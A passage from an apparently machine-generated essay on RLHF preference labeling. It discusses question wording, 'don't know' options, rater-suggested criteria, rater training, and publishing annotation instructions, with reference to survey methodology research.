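| No instructions or title | 60% | 25% | 15% |

Averaging across wordings corrects the shortage of questions that "complete" would have caused on its own. It can't recover the council option, because nobody thought of it under any wording, and more synonyms under the same title wouldn't change that. To recover that option, the developer has to change the title or ask people who haven't seen the current one.

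"Complete" and "helpful" are arguably different criteria. If they are, the average mixes the two and measures neither. A company that knows which one it wants should use that word and explain it.

### Letting raters add what is missing

A rater who dislikes both replies needs some way to say so. Survey researchers disagree about "don't know" options. Some think they make it easy to avoid thinking, while others think forcing an answer produces false opinions. The evidence from labeling is reassuring but limited. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter report an experiment in which half of the labelers had a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels didn't change. In another project, people who labeled relationships in text could mark an item as uncertain. They did so more often for types of text that the model also had trouble with, so the marks were informative.

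Neither study tested a "neither" button for chatbot replies, but "other" options have a weak record in surveys, which suggests that the button would recover few missing options. A text box lets the occasional rater name a better reply, but someone has to read what they write.

The developer also has to be able to use the answers. OpenAI dropped its raters' ties when training its reward model, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded "can't tell" answers. Dropping these answers avoids recording a preference that doesn't exist, but the model never learns that the two replies were equally good. Free text such as "both should have asked when the heating failed" is even harder to use, because it describes a reply that has no score. Ouyang and colleagues suggested letting raters edit replies or write critiques. Developers could add edited replies to the pool that other raters compare, so that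 one rater's idea becomes an option for the others.

Developers can tackle the problem earlier by gathering criteria from raters before finalizing the rubric. They show people some requests, ask what would make a reply good or bad, and use the answers to draft the criteria, much like starting a survey project with open questions. This should help most when the participants know about harms or needs that the designers don't. Röttger and colleagues warn that guidelines may disregard minority views if marginalized people don't help write them.

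The developer still has to decide which suggestions to keep. This is no problem under the extension model, where the suggestions are only advice. But under the authority model, a company defeats the purpose of collecting criteria from the public if it keeps only those it likes.

### Training raters and publishing instructions

The van experiments give training the best experimental support of these controls, although only the easier of the two rules carried over to another game. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter recommend that annotators pass a test on items with known answers before they start, report unclear instructions early, and have their agreement monitored as they work. This works well for prescriptive tasks, but if the aim is to learn what a population thinks, training people toward known answers removes the differences the developer wants to measure.

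Raters can also record which rule they applied to each item. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes this because datasets usually include the label but not the guideline behind it. If two raters disagree about the landlord letter, and one cites the rule against invented facts while the other cites the rule about completing the task, the designers can see that their rules conflict. Recording the rule takes time on every item, and raters may choose one to justify a decision they have already made.

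Publishing the instructions shows outsiders which view the raters had to apply, though it doesn't change the labels. Röttger and colleagues regard this as an advantage of prescriptive annotation, because people can examine a written rule and object to it. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter also want developers to release screenshots of the labeling page and explain how they chose the labelers. Readers need the screenshots because the instructions alone don't show what appeared beside the buttons.

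Without this information, outsiders can't distinguish a chatbot that ignores its instructions from one that follows instructions they would dislike. Lambert notes that because commercial RLHF is secret, outsiders can't check whether a model's behavior matches what its annotators had to look for. By contrast, OpenAI published InstructGPT's rule on clarifying questions, so readers can argue about whether the tenant's request was confusing enough to justify one.
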